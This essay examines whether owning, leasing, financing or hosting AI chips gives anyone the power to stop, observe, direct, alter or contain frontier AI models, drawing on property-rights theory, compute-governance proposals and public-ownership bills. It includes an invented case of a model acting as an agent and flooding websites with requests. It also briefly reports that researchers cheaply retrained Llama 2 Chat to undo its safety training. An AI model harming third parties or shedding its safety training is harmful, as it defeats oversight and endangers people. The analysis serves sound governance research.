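# Whether legal control of AI compute gives control over frontier AI systems

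## What is owned, who runs it and what control means

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software through which people use it. Companies make and run these systems on compute, which means both the chips, servers and data centres that do the calculations and the processing they supply. Someone owns the chips, someone else may lease or operate them, and at least one government has authority over the place where they are located.

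Legal control of compute means any right over this hardware that a court or regulator would uphold. Effective control over an AI system means the practical ability to do something to it, such as switch it off or change it, with or without a legal right to do so. How far legal control of compute gives effective control over the system matters to investors, governments that build or regulate data centres, and people who worry that nobody could halt a dangerous system.

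### From the weights to the power supply

The model at the centre of the system is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a neural network as layers of connected processing nodes. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight", and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough compute can run the model.

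Developers then build software around the model. In the experts' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Further software, called scaffolding, lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal with little supervision. A model equipped this way is an AI agent. All of this runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling to work.

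Training a model and running it are separate uses of compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. A later stage refines the model with less compute and more human labour. Inference, which is running the model each time someone uses it, now takes more compute because newer models work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

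In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, the network engineer Cruzes (2026) compares training and inference as loads on a data centre. Training links thousands of chips so tightly that they act as a single machine, and it is very hard to move. Operators can replicate inference at several sites, though it should stay fairly close to its users. Cutting the power during training therefore interrupts work that operators may be unable to continue elsewhere, whereas cutting power to an inference cluster may remove only one of many places where the model runs.

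### The parties around one data centre

A single site can involve several companies. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI stands on the campus of another company, Lancium (Crusoe, 2024). Crusoe, an infrastructure company, formed a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for the buildings (Crusoe, 2025).

JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, and one large cloud company leased the whole campus long-term, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers. The tenant is Oracle. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*, reported that the lease runs for 15 years and that Crusoe would operate the facility, while OpenAI has a separate deal with Oracle. Oracle also owns the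 chips, which Nvidia designed, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* by Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI puts the cost of the full campus at about $31 billion.

The parties are a chip designer, an owner of the chips, lenders, a landlord, an operator, a developer and a host state. The companies also have home states, whose laws still apply to them abroad. At Abilene the main companies are American, so the United States is both host and home state. If Oracle and OpenAI made the same arrangement in Norway, Norway would have authority over the building and the United States over the companies operating in it.

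Elsewhere a fund owns the chips but has no part in running them. The investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that was spending $5.4 billion on Nvidia chips and other equipment to lease to a subsidiary of the developer xAI. According to State Street's summary of the terms, a newly created company buys the chips and leases them out for five years. The lenders have first claim on the assets, and SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, guarantees the lease. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent.

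Even a chip company can help finance the chips. Capacity, a trade publication, describes a $35 billion arrangement for chips leased to the developer Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the chips sell for less than the debt, the chip company Broadcom makes up the shortfall for the senior lenders.

Epoch AI attributes chips to owners "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", because joint ventures and loans secured on the chips make ownership unclear. It counts rented compute under the cloud company that provides it, including most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

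### Five legal terms

Title is legal ownership, which the owner keeps even when someone else holds the property. Possession is physical control, which for chips means having access to the racks and the power to keep other people away from them. A lease transfers possession and use, but not title, for a fixed term in return for rent.

A licence is a permission. An owner can license someone to use a thing without handing it over, and a state can license an act that its law otherwise forbids, such as exporting a chip. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules for people, things and acts, usually because they are on its territory or because a company has its legal seat there.

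These distinctions seldom matter for most property, because the owner also possesses it. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that an owner's rights are much the same as a possessor's. That remark fits large AI clusters poorly. The legal owner may be a company with no staff, and the people with physical access to the machines may work for the landlord of the company that leases the machines from the owner.

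### What an owner may decide

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership by what it adds to a contract. No contract covers everything, so the paper distinguishes specific rights, which the parties write down, from residual rights, which cover whatever they left out. Because writing everything down costs too much, one party buys all the residual rights, and Grossman and Hart call that purchase ownership.

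In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells unexpectedly well and the publisher wants a further print run, but the contract doesn't provide for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more. The two sides can still make a deal, but the printer can refuse, and so gets a better price.

The same thing can happen with chips. Suppose a developer rents ten thousand of them for a year under a contract that sets the price, hours of service and prohibited uses, but does not cover who may keep the records of network traffic. On this theory, the owner of the servers decides who may keep them.

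*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines the owner's right as only the ability to exclude others from the asset. A small calculation in the paper shows how much that right can be worth. A chef can learn, at a cost of 100 to himself, a cuisine that will be worth 240 to one rich customer aboard a yacht. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easily replaced.

If the skipper owns the yacht, three people have to agree before dinner takes place. With an equal split each gets 80, which is less than the 100 it costs the chef to learn the cuisine, so he does not learn it. If the customer owns the yacht, only the chef and the customer need to agree, the chef gets 120, and he goes ahead. The skipper would get his 80 solely for owning the yacht, and only because no other yachts are cruising nearby, a condition Hart and Moore state in passing. Similarly, an owner of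 chips has leverage over a developer to the extent that the developer cannot get chips elsewhere.

A second limit on exclusion is that the owner of an asset may still depend on the people who know how to use it. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that buys the coal mine next door so that it can decide which coal the mine produces. The purchase is not worth much if the mine's manager is indispensable, because she can hold out for more money as an employee just as she did as an owner. Similarly, a fund that took back its chips from a developer would have the machines, but the developer would still have the weights and the engineers who understand them.

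Hart and Moore also separate the right to control an asset from the right to the profit it yields, since different people can hold them. A fund that leases out its chips for five years on triple-net terms keeps an income but gives up most decisions about the chips during the lease. This is consistent with Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership, under which an owner keeps only the rights that he has not signed away and that no government has taken.

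Grossman and Hart say outright that they do not distinguish between ownership and control, so their theory assumes that legal ownership of chips brings control and cannot show it. During a lease, the tenant may be the one who decides on uses the contract doesn't cover, as the printer who owns the press does in their example.

Hart discusses contracts that shift control to the investor when a business does badly, for instance when earnings drop below an agreed level. A lender with a claim on chips normally has to wait for a similar event, such as a missed payment, before it can enforce that claim. Alarming behavior by a model running on the chips would give the lender no new rights while payments continued, unless the loan contract made that behavior a default.

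### Five powers

Control over an AI system is easier to discuss in parts. It comes down to five powers:

- to stop the system, on particular hardware or everywhere
- to observe it, which means knowing what it does and not merely that the chips are busy
- to direct its use, by deciding which tasks it performs and for whom
- to alter it, by changing the weights or the software around them
- to keep copies of it from spreading

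Someone can hold one of these without holding another. A landlord who can cut a site's electricity can stop a model running there without knowing what it was doing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A business that pays for access to a model can direct it within the developer's rules but cannot change its weights.

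A developer that releases an "open-weight" model, one whose weights anyone can download, can still alter its own copy. But it permanently loses the fifth power, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and everyone who has a copy can alter it too.

Stopping needs the most care because it can mean two things. Switching off a cluster stops the model there, but stopping the model altogether requires stopping every copy that has hardware to run on. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites that OpenAI is to use, with SoftBank due to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the other five. Once all seven are running, SoftBank could shut down its hardware and OpenAI's models could still run at the other five sites.

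Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a condition to each power. They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should happen. An off switch gives little protection if nobody has the authority to use it. In other cases, someone has clear authority to stop a system but no technical means of doing so.

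### An invented case

Suppose a fund in country A buys 30,000 chips and leases them for five years to a cloud company, which installs and operates them in its own data centre, also in country A. The lease lets the fund count the chips once a year and take them back if the rent stops. The cloud company rents the chips' processing power to a developer in country B. It promises not to look at the developer's data, and it may suspend the service for non-payment, unlawful use or danger to its network. The developer runs its model on the 30,000 chips and keeps a second copy of the weights in country B, where it has some chips of its own.

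Eight months later the model, working as an agent for the developer's customers, begins to flood other people's websites with requests. It is unclear whether this is unlawful, and neither contract has a clause that plainly covers it.

The fund's directors want the model switched off. The fund owns every chip the model runs on but has no right to interfere, so they ask the cloud company to do it. The company's lawyers are unsure whether it may suspend the service, but its technicians could do so within a minute and leave any dispute over damages until later. The developer can rewrite the model's instructions, retrain it or move the work elsewhere. The government of country A can order the cloud company to shut the model down, but it has no police in country B to enforce the order.

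| Power | Who holds it by law | Who holds it in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the model on these chips | The developer; the cloud company, on the grounds in its contract; country A, by order; the fund, only after unpaid rent | The developer and the cloud company, at once; country A, through the cloud company |
| Stop the model everywhere | The developer; country B, by order to the developer | The developer, if nobody else has a copy |
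| Observe the model | The developer; the cloud company, for traffic and power use only | The developer; the cloud company, perhaps further than its promise allows |
| Direct its use | The developer, within the contract's limits | The developer and its customers |
| Alter it | The developer | The developer, and anyone who obtains the weights |
| Keep copies from spreading | The developer, as holder of a trade secret; the cloud company, under its duty of confidence | The developer and the cloud company together, since a leak at either is enough |

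The fund owns all the hardware but does not appear in the last column. Even after a default, it would need a court order and then someone to give it access to the building.

Small changes to the facts would alter the table a good deal. If the fund ran the data centre itself, it would take over the cloud company's entries. If the developer had no chips at home and could rent none elsewhere, switching off these 30,000 chips would stop the model everywhere, at least until new hardware arrived. If the weights were already public, nobody could hold the last power in the table.

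A right's usefulness also depends on whom it binds and when it applies. A right against the cloud company does not cover the developer's copy in country B, and the fund can recover its chips only when the lease ends, by which time they are five years old. Asking whether ownership of compute gives control of AI is therefore too coarse. A more precise question is which of the five powers each legal right over compute secures, against whom, and for how long. The right may be title, a lease, a lender's claim, a licence condition or a state's jurisdiction.

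## The case that whoever controls compute controls frontier AI

The fund in the invented case owned every chip but could do almost nothing with them. Many researchers still think hardware gives governments their best means of governing frontier AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of this view.

The argument is that compute is easier for an outsider to find, count, hand out and withhold than anything else a developer needs. A frontier model needs an enormous amount of it, so a government that can do these things has some control over who builds such models. This is a more careful claim than the slogan that whoever controls compute controls AI.

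### Why chips rather than data, algorithms or people

The case for controlling compute depends on compute being important to frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew about 350 million-fold in 13 years. It doubled roughly every six months, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more. They had good reason to, because researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall steadily as its compute, data and size grow.

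Four properties make compute governable. The first is that a frontier cluster is detectable, because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Twenty thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses them needs permits and a grid connection.

Compute is also excludable, meaning someone can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to run a model must have chips or rent time on somebody else's, and whoever has the chips can disconnect the network or the power. Processing capacity one developer is using is not available to another.

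Compute can be measured, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds these three companies therefore affects most frontier developers.

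The claim that compute is excludable depends on who possesses the chips rather than who owns them. In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues assume that whoever possesses a chip has both the right and the ability to configure its network connections. A fund that has leased out its chips normally has neither the right nor the ability to do this until the lease ends.

They rate the other inputs to AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

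| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements rest on reasoning rather than measurement. Data and algorithms are information, so they are easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Talent is hard to compare (citation counts, for example, favour older researchers), and free societies limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about.

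The last column of the table matters most here. People worried about AI want to control the trained model, which is almost as hard to contain as an algorithm. So the case for controlling compute is mainly a case for controlling models indirectly, before they exist.

Sastry and colleagues don't think regulating how people use finished models is enough, because running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, and a thief who takes the weights can run them in secret. Training the model requires a cluster that is hard to hide.

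### What a government could do with compute

The most modest use of control over compute is to give a government more information, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility. A government can estimate from the size of clusters who is able to train a frontier model. It can also require cloud companies to report very large computing jobs, or keep a register of chip sales so that it notices when chips go missing. Sastry and colleagues concede that a government cannot tell which models are in a data centre just by finding it. To learn that, it needs the data centre's owner to monitor and report, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrets.

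Governments can also influence who gets compute, as they already do by subsidising computing for universities or restricting chip exports. The boldest option in the paper is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at whatever pace seemed safe. If AI appeared to be moving somewhat too fast, the reserve might fill half of the last six months' orders and hold back the rest for at least another six months.

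Even a reserve would leave developers with the chips they already had, so it would slow the growth of compute without reversing it. It would also need a lot of public money up front, and the chips would lose value while held in reserve.

The simplest form of enforcement is to cut off a rule-breaking developer's access to compute. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that stop working without a valid licence, and training runs that start only when several parties unlock them together, as with some nuclear weapons. They describe these technical methods as highly speculative.

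### Four jobs for the cloud company

Most governments don't run AI data centres, so they need someone else to monitor the use of compute and cut off access. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving this job to compute providers, the companies that make computing power available to developers. Money-laundering rules already make banks identify their customers, keep records and refuse suspicious business, and compute providers could do the same for large AI jobs. Under the proposal, they would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

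A securer protects the building, machines and network, and therefore any weights stored there. Heim and colleagues judged that if customers also invested in security, existing precautions would probably keep out opportunists but not expert attackers with money and patience. Providers already supply much of this protection for commercial reasons. The law would set a minimum standard, as American rules do for data centres that hold health or defence data.

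Record keeping is easier, because providers need to know who used which machines, and for how long, to bill their customers. The law would have to specify which of these records providers must keep and when a regulator may see them. It would also have to cover domestic customers, whom the American rules of the time left out.

A verifier checks what customers tell it, and some of these checks take only arithmetic. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. Sixty thousand of them, running for 90 days at 34% of that speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues give this as roughly the cluster a developer would need to reach 10^26 operations, the American reporting threshold at the time. On these figures about 38,000 chips would be enough, so a regulator that looked only for clusters of 60,000 or more would miss some runs that reach the threshold.

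A customer could also train part of a model with one provider and continue with another, staying below the threshold at both. Providers would therefore have to track how much compute a customer uses and how fast, and share some information with each other. The law would need to specify what a provider must check and when it must report a suspicion.

Billing and network data can probably also show whether a customer is training a large model or running one for users, but they cannot show which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check those things, a provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which providers promise not to do without permission unless the law compels them or they need to in order to keep the cluster working. Techniques that let a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest were still under development.

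The enforcer's role requires the most legal authority. Providers already close accounts routinely, but in 2024 no American authority could make them stop a customer, foreign or domestic, from training a dangerous model. The emergency powers behind the cloud rules applied only to dealings with foreigners and depended on a continuing national emergency. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information from companies but gave it no clear way to verify the answers. Heim and colleagues therefore call for new legislation that says when a developer may use compute on a large scale and who decides.

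Heim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their plan. Some developers are their own compute providers, as Google is, and others have close financial ties to theirs. Provider and developer then both gain from fast progress and have a reason to file false reports together. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers.

### What became law

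Compute entered the law mostly as a way of deciding which models to regulate. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the thresholds in the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models above 10^26. (The paper gives these figures as operations per second, but both are totals for a whole training run.) For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order's threshold was a thousand times lower.

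Besides setting a threshold, the American order required companies to declare any cluster above a certain size, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized the detailed rule for cloud providers when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European threshold survived, but it is the part of the programme that depends least on who controls the chips. The duties attached to it, which have applied since August 2025, fall on the developer and don't require the owner or operator of a data centre to check anything or cut anyone off. Sastry and colleagues had themselves distinguished using training compute to decide which systems to regulate from using control of the hardware as leverage.

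Stronger measures may also meet resistance in court. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found someone else to do it before a judge heard the dispute, so the case never settled how much power the government had over the company. A chip company ordered to build monitoring into its products could raise a similar objection.

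### Scarcity in 2026

The law has moved slowly, but the economic argument has grown stronger. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate 2026 spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or around 2% of the country's GDP. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

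The cost of waiting shows that compute is scarce, which large spending alone does not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. A one-year delay would reduce the American data centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it by less, about $441 million. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant information is private, but the cost of a delay far exceeds most other costs.

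Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders of compute. By 2026 they were often waiting for electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. GE Vernova, which makes the gas turbines that some operators use instead of the grid, says it is sold out through 2028.

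Compute is scarce, which gives leverage to anyone who can withhold it. But when electricity is the bottleneck, a grid operator or planning authority can delay a cluster without having any right over the chips.

The scarce capacity is also concentrated in a few places. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon cluster in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Ownership is concentrated too, with Google alone holding about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

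Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that democracies should work together to host as much of the world's AI compute as they can. A state that hosts compute can tax it, inspect it and regulate access to it, and can bargain more easily with a company that has invested billions in its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. They say governments should speed up permits and grid connections, which matter more than subsidies, and coordinate on supply chains and safety research. They fear that otherwise authoritarian states will use AI for repression and military dominance, and will hide their accidents.

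They compare a large host, or a group of hosts, to the oil exporters in OPEC. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could give its hosts leverage if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. As with Hart and Moore's yacht, the comparison depends on the customer having nowhere else to go. That condition holds fairly well in a shortage, at least for a while. It would hold less well if new capacity caught up with demand, and a host that carried out the threat even once would probably find it harder to attract the next data centre.

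### What the authors concede

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that domestic compute makes influence over AI much more likely but does not guarantee sovereignty. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Kenya, for example, would still be largely foreign-run, and the host "does not automatically control the models trained there". A model running in a local data centre also falls behind its rivals if its developer stops sending updates.

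Sastry and colleagues also concede that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed for any given ability, though they expect the most capable models to keep needing very large clusters as long as adding compute keeps improving them. They also acknowledge that buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and that some dangerous models may be small from the start. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, and controls tight enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

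With $200 and a single chip, researchers retrained Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer most requests for harmful information. This undid Meta's safety training, and no rule about large clusters would have applied to their work.

Some of the concessions are about what could happen if control of compute works. A government that can use it to stop a reckless developer can also use it to favour a friendly company or cut off a critic. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of their own longer paper, adds that readers should be suspicious of research on this subject with co-authors from OpenAI. This suspicion is fair, although the proposals would bind OpenAI as well.

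### Which of the five powers it would secure

If every step of the argument is sound and the law gives compute providers all four roles, the resulting powers would belong to whoever possesses the chips and to any government that can give that party orders, while ownership alone would confer none of them.

The argument is strongest when control means the power to stop a system. A provider could prevent a new frontier model from being created by refusing to let a developer train it. It could also close a customer's account, which would stop everything that customer runs on its machines. In 2024, providers could not single out one model and stop only that model without looking at the customer's code or data. To stop a finished model everywhere, governments would need the help of every provider on whose chips a copy might run.

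A compute provider can measure how much compute a customer uses and can probably tell training from inference, but it can't tell from these measurements what the model is doing for its users.

A government that controls compute would have even less precise control over what AI is used for. It could reserve chips for medical research, or refuse them to a developer without a licence, but it would not choose the tasks that a running model performs.

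The argument does not show that a compute provider can alter a system. The provider can deny a developer the compute for retraining, but it cannot change a model whose weights it has promised not to touch.

A provider can guard the weights in its own building, and a shortage of large clusters would make it hard for a thief to serve a stolen model to millions of people. But neither would recover a stolen copy, and the Llama experiment shows how cheaply its new holder might retrain it.

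## Proposals for public ownership within one country

Compute governance leaves chips with their private owners and gives the state rights against those owners. Under other proposals, the public would own an entire AI developer, data centres and the chips inside them, or shares in AI companies.

The best argument for public ownership follows from Grossman and Hart's idea of residual rights. A regulator can use only the powers a legislature has already written down, while an owner can also decide matters that nobody foresaw. In the invented case, a government that owned the developer could have switched the model off at once, but one that only regulated it would have needed a legal basis. The argument works only if the public gets the right to make decisions as well as a share of the profit, and the proposals differ a good deal on whether it would.

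### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 more, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill. Issuing only 50 would give the Treasury a third. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off the AI part within 90 days.

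The bill covers cloud companies and chip makers as well as developers. In every case, the public would own shares in the company, which would keep title to its chips and buildings.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The President would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The directors the commission chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this cost the company money. Sanders's office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people".

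It is less clear how many directors the commission could choose. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, had promised "equal representation" on each board. Under the bill, the commission would elect directors "in the largest number" that its shares allow. If a company lets shareholders put all their votes on a few candidates, half the shares will elect half the board. Most large American companies fill each seat separately, so a holder with half the votes could win every seat unless all the other shareholders voted together.

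In some companies, ordinary shareholders don't control the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The Treasury would receive half of any class of shares that carries such a right, but if the right doesn't come from shares, the public might own half the company without being able to elect any directors.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* describes an agenda of only regulation: protection from higher electricity bills, independent safety assessments and clearer liability. President Trump opposes even this kind of binding rule.

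### Shares without votes

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders about the proposal. According to Hajdari in *Public ownership of AI?*, Altman told the senator that he supported the principle but not the 50% figure. Trump also liked the idea, and spoke of a "partnership with the American public". Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, described Trump's version as voluntary and passive, with no votes or board seats. It was modelled on the 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel that the government bought in 2025.

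According to a July report, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (relayed in Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). When Trump was later asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a stake.

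By late 2026 the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Analysts quoted in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* say many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. The Intel stake cost $8.9 billion and was recently worth about $41 billion, but it came with no board seat.

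A government can have power over a company's decisions even if its shareholding is small. At U.S. Steel, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto certain company decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people want the public to hold non-voting shares in AI companies, to spread the profits, while others want golden shares with a veto for threats to public safety. Only the golden shares would give the government any formal say over an AI system.

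### Owners who do not control

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means studied this gap in the 200 largest American companies outside finance in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They defined control as the practical power to choose the board of directors. In 44% of the companies, with 58% of the combined wealth, no shareholder owned enough to have that power. Ownership was so scattered that the managers in effect chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

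A passive stake of any size fails their test, but Sanders's stake would probably pass it easily. In one of their cases, John D. Rockefeller Jr. forced out the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929 with less than 15% of the votes, after an expensive campaign for other shareholders' support. A commission with half the votes would start from a much stronger position than Rockefeller did.

But public ownership would add another separation between ownership and control. Citizens would elect a President and a Congress, who would choose commissioners, who would choose directors, who would supervise the executives in charge of the engineers. These layers would stand between the citizens, who would own half the company, and the engineers, who know what the model does. Unlike the small shareholders Berle and Means described, citizens could not sell their interest in the public fund if they disliked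 the management. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so voters could see how it had used its shares, but not necessarily what its directors had learned.

### Half a developer that rents its chips

Suppose a developer has 100 shares and a board of eight, and rents all its chips from two cloud companies. It issues another 100 shares to a public fund. A few months later, its newest model, which millions of people use, starts behaving in an alarming way that no law covers.

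If the fund's shares carry no votes or board seats, the fund can read the published accounts and collect any dividends. It can also ask the managers to act, but its shares give it no power to make them do so.

Suppose instead that the fund has chosen four of the eight directors. The public then has more power over the next model than over the one already running. The fund's directors can see the board's papers, question the managers, and block anything that needs the board's approval, such as the budget for a new training run, because a tied vote fails. But a motion to switch off the current model would also fail on a tie, and the managers don't need a vote to keep it running.

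A fifth director would change this. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the AI plan of Abdul El-Sayed, who has since been elected senator for Michigan, includes "50%+1" of the board under the heading of democratic control. A majority could order the chief executive to stop the model, and dismiss them if they refused.

| Power | Half the shares, no votes or seats | Four of eight directors | Five of eight directors |
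| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the model | None | Can block a new training run or release that needs board approval, but cannot switch off a running model | Can order the developer to switch off every copy it runs |
| Observe it | Published information only | Board papers and answers from managers | The same, and can order tests and audits |
| Direct its use | None | Can block new business that needs board approval | Can set the developer's policy |
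| Alter it | None | None without another director's vote | Can order retraining, which the engineers carry out |
| Keep copies from spreading | None | Can block publication of the weights if the question reaches the board | Can forbid publication and order better security |

In all three versions the fund has no rights of its own against the cloud companies. It has to act through the developer, which has only the rights in its rental contracts. Those contracts may also make it expensive to stop the models. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to compute over the next decade, of which about 80% is non-cancellable. The company would therefore owe more than $400 billion whether or not it used the chips. A public fund that took half of such a company would own half of a business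 with those debts. Its directors could stop the models, but the company would still have to make the payments.

Sanders's bill would also give the fund a half stake in each large cloud company, so public directors might sit on the boards of both parties to the rental contract. But another clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating how they compete. If the commission made every developer suspend training for six months, the developers' other shareholders could argue that this was coordination. The commission might therefore have to act on one company at a time to give the public the power Sanders wants it to have to "slow it down".

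### Taking over a whole developer

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take full ownership of the two companies and turn them into public agencies if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company will ever make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, and free rivals are only a few months behind.

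The proposal would split each AI company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, with Congress overseeing it. The part that runs the computers would become a utility, perhaps under local or regional ownership, with rules on what it could charge.

This would give the public far more control than the half-stake does. The government would hold the weights and employ the engineers, so it would start with all five powers over the company's models. Whether it kept them would depend partly on the staff. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would match salaries to the civil service's and let anyone who objected leave. Engineers at a frontier developer may be as hard to replace as Hart's mine manager, and they have more employers to choose from.

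OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a government that took over the companies would get their contracts but not the data centres. It would have to buy or seize the chips separately, or keep renting them. The competition from free models that makes the companies likely to fail could also make them less useful to own. If those models really are only a few months behind, switching off a nationalised model would leave similar ones running elsewhere.

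There was little sign of failure in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion.

### Public land and public machines

The federal government owns a lot of land on which companies would like to build data centres. As a landlord, it can refuse a site or attach conditions to it, but owning the land does not give it access to the machines. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, would prefer a ban on data centres on federal land. If that is impossible, its *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* asks Congress to require that public research institutions own and operate them. The data centres could not support weapons research, fossil-fuel extraction, predictive policing or immigration enforcement, and would report to a federal agency every month.

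An institution that both owns and runs its machines can stop any job on them and decide which projects they serve. Kim cites a dam on the Tennessee River as a precedent. Congress rejected Henry Ford's offer to lease it, and a public authority created later ran the dam itself.

AI Now's proposed data centres are meant for research outside what it calls the "bigger is better" approach, and it does not expect them to host frontier models. They would therefore offer an alternative to the frontier developers without giving anyone control over those developers.

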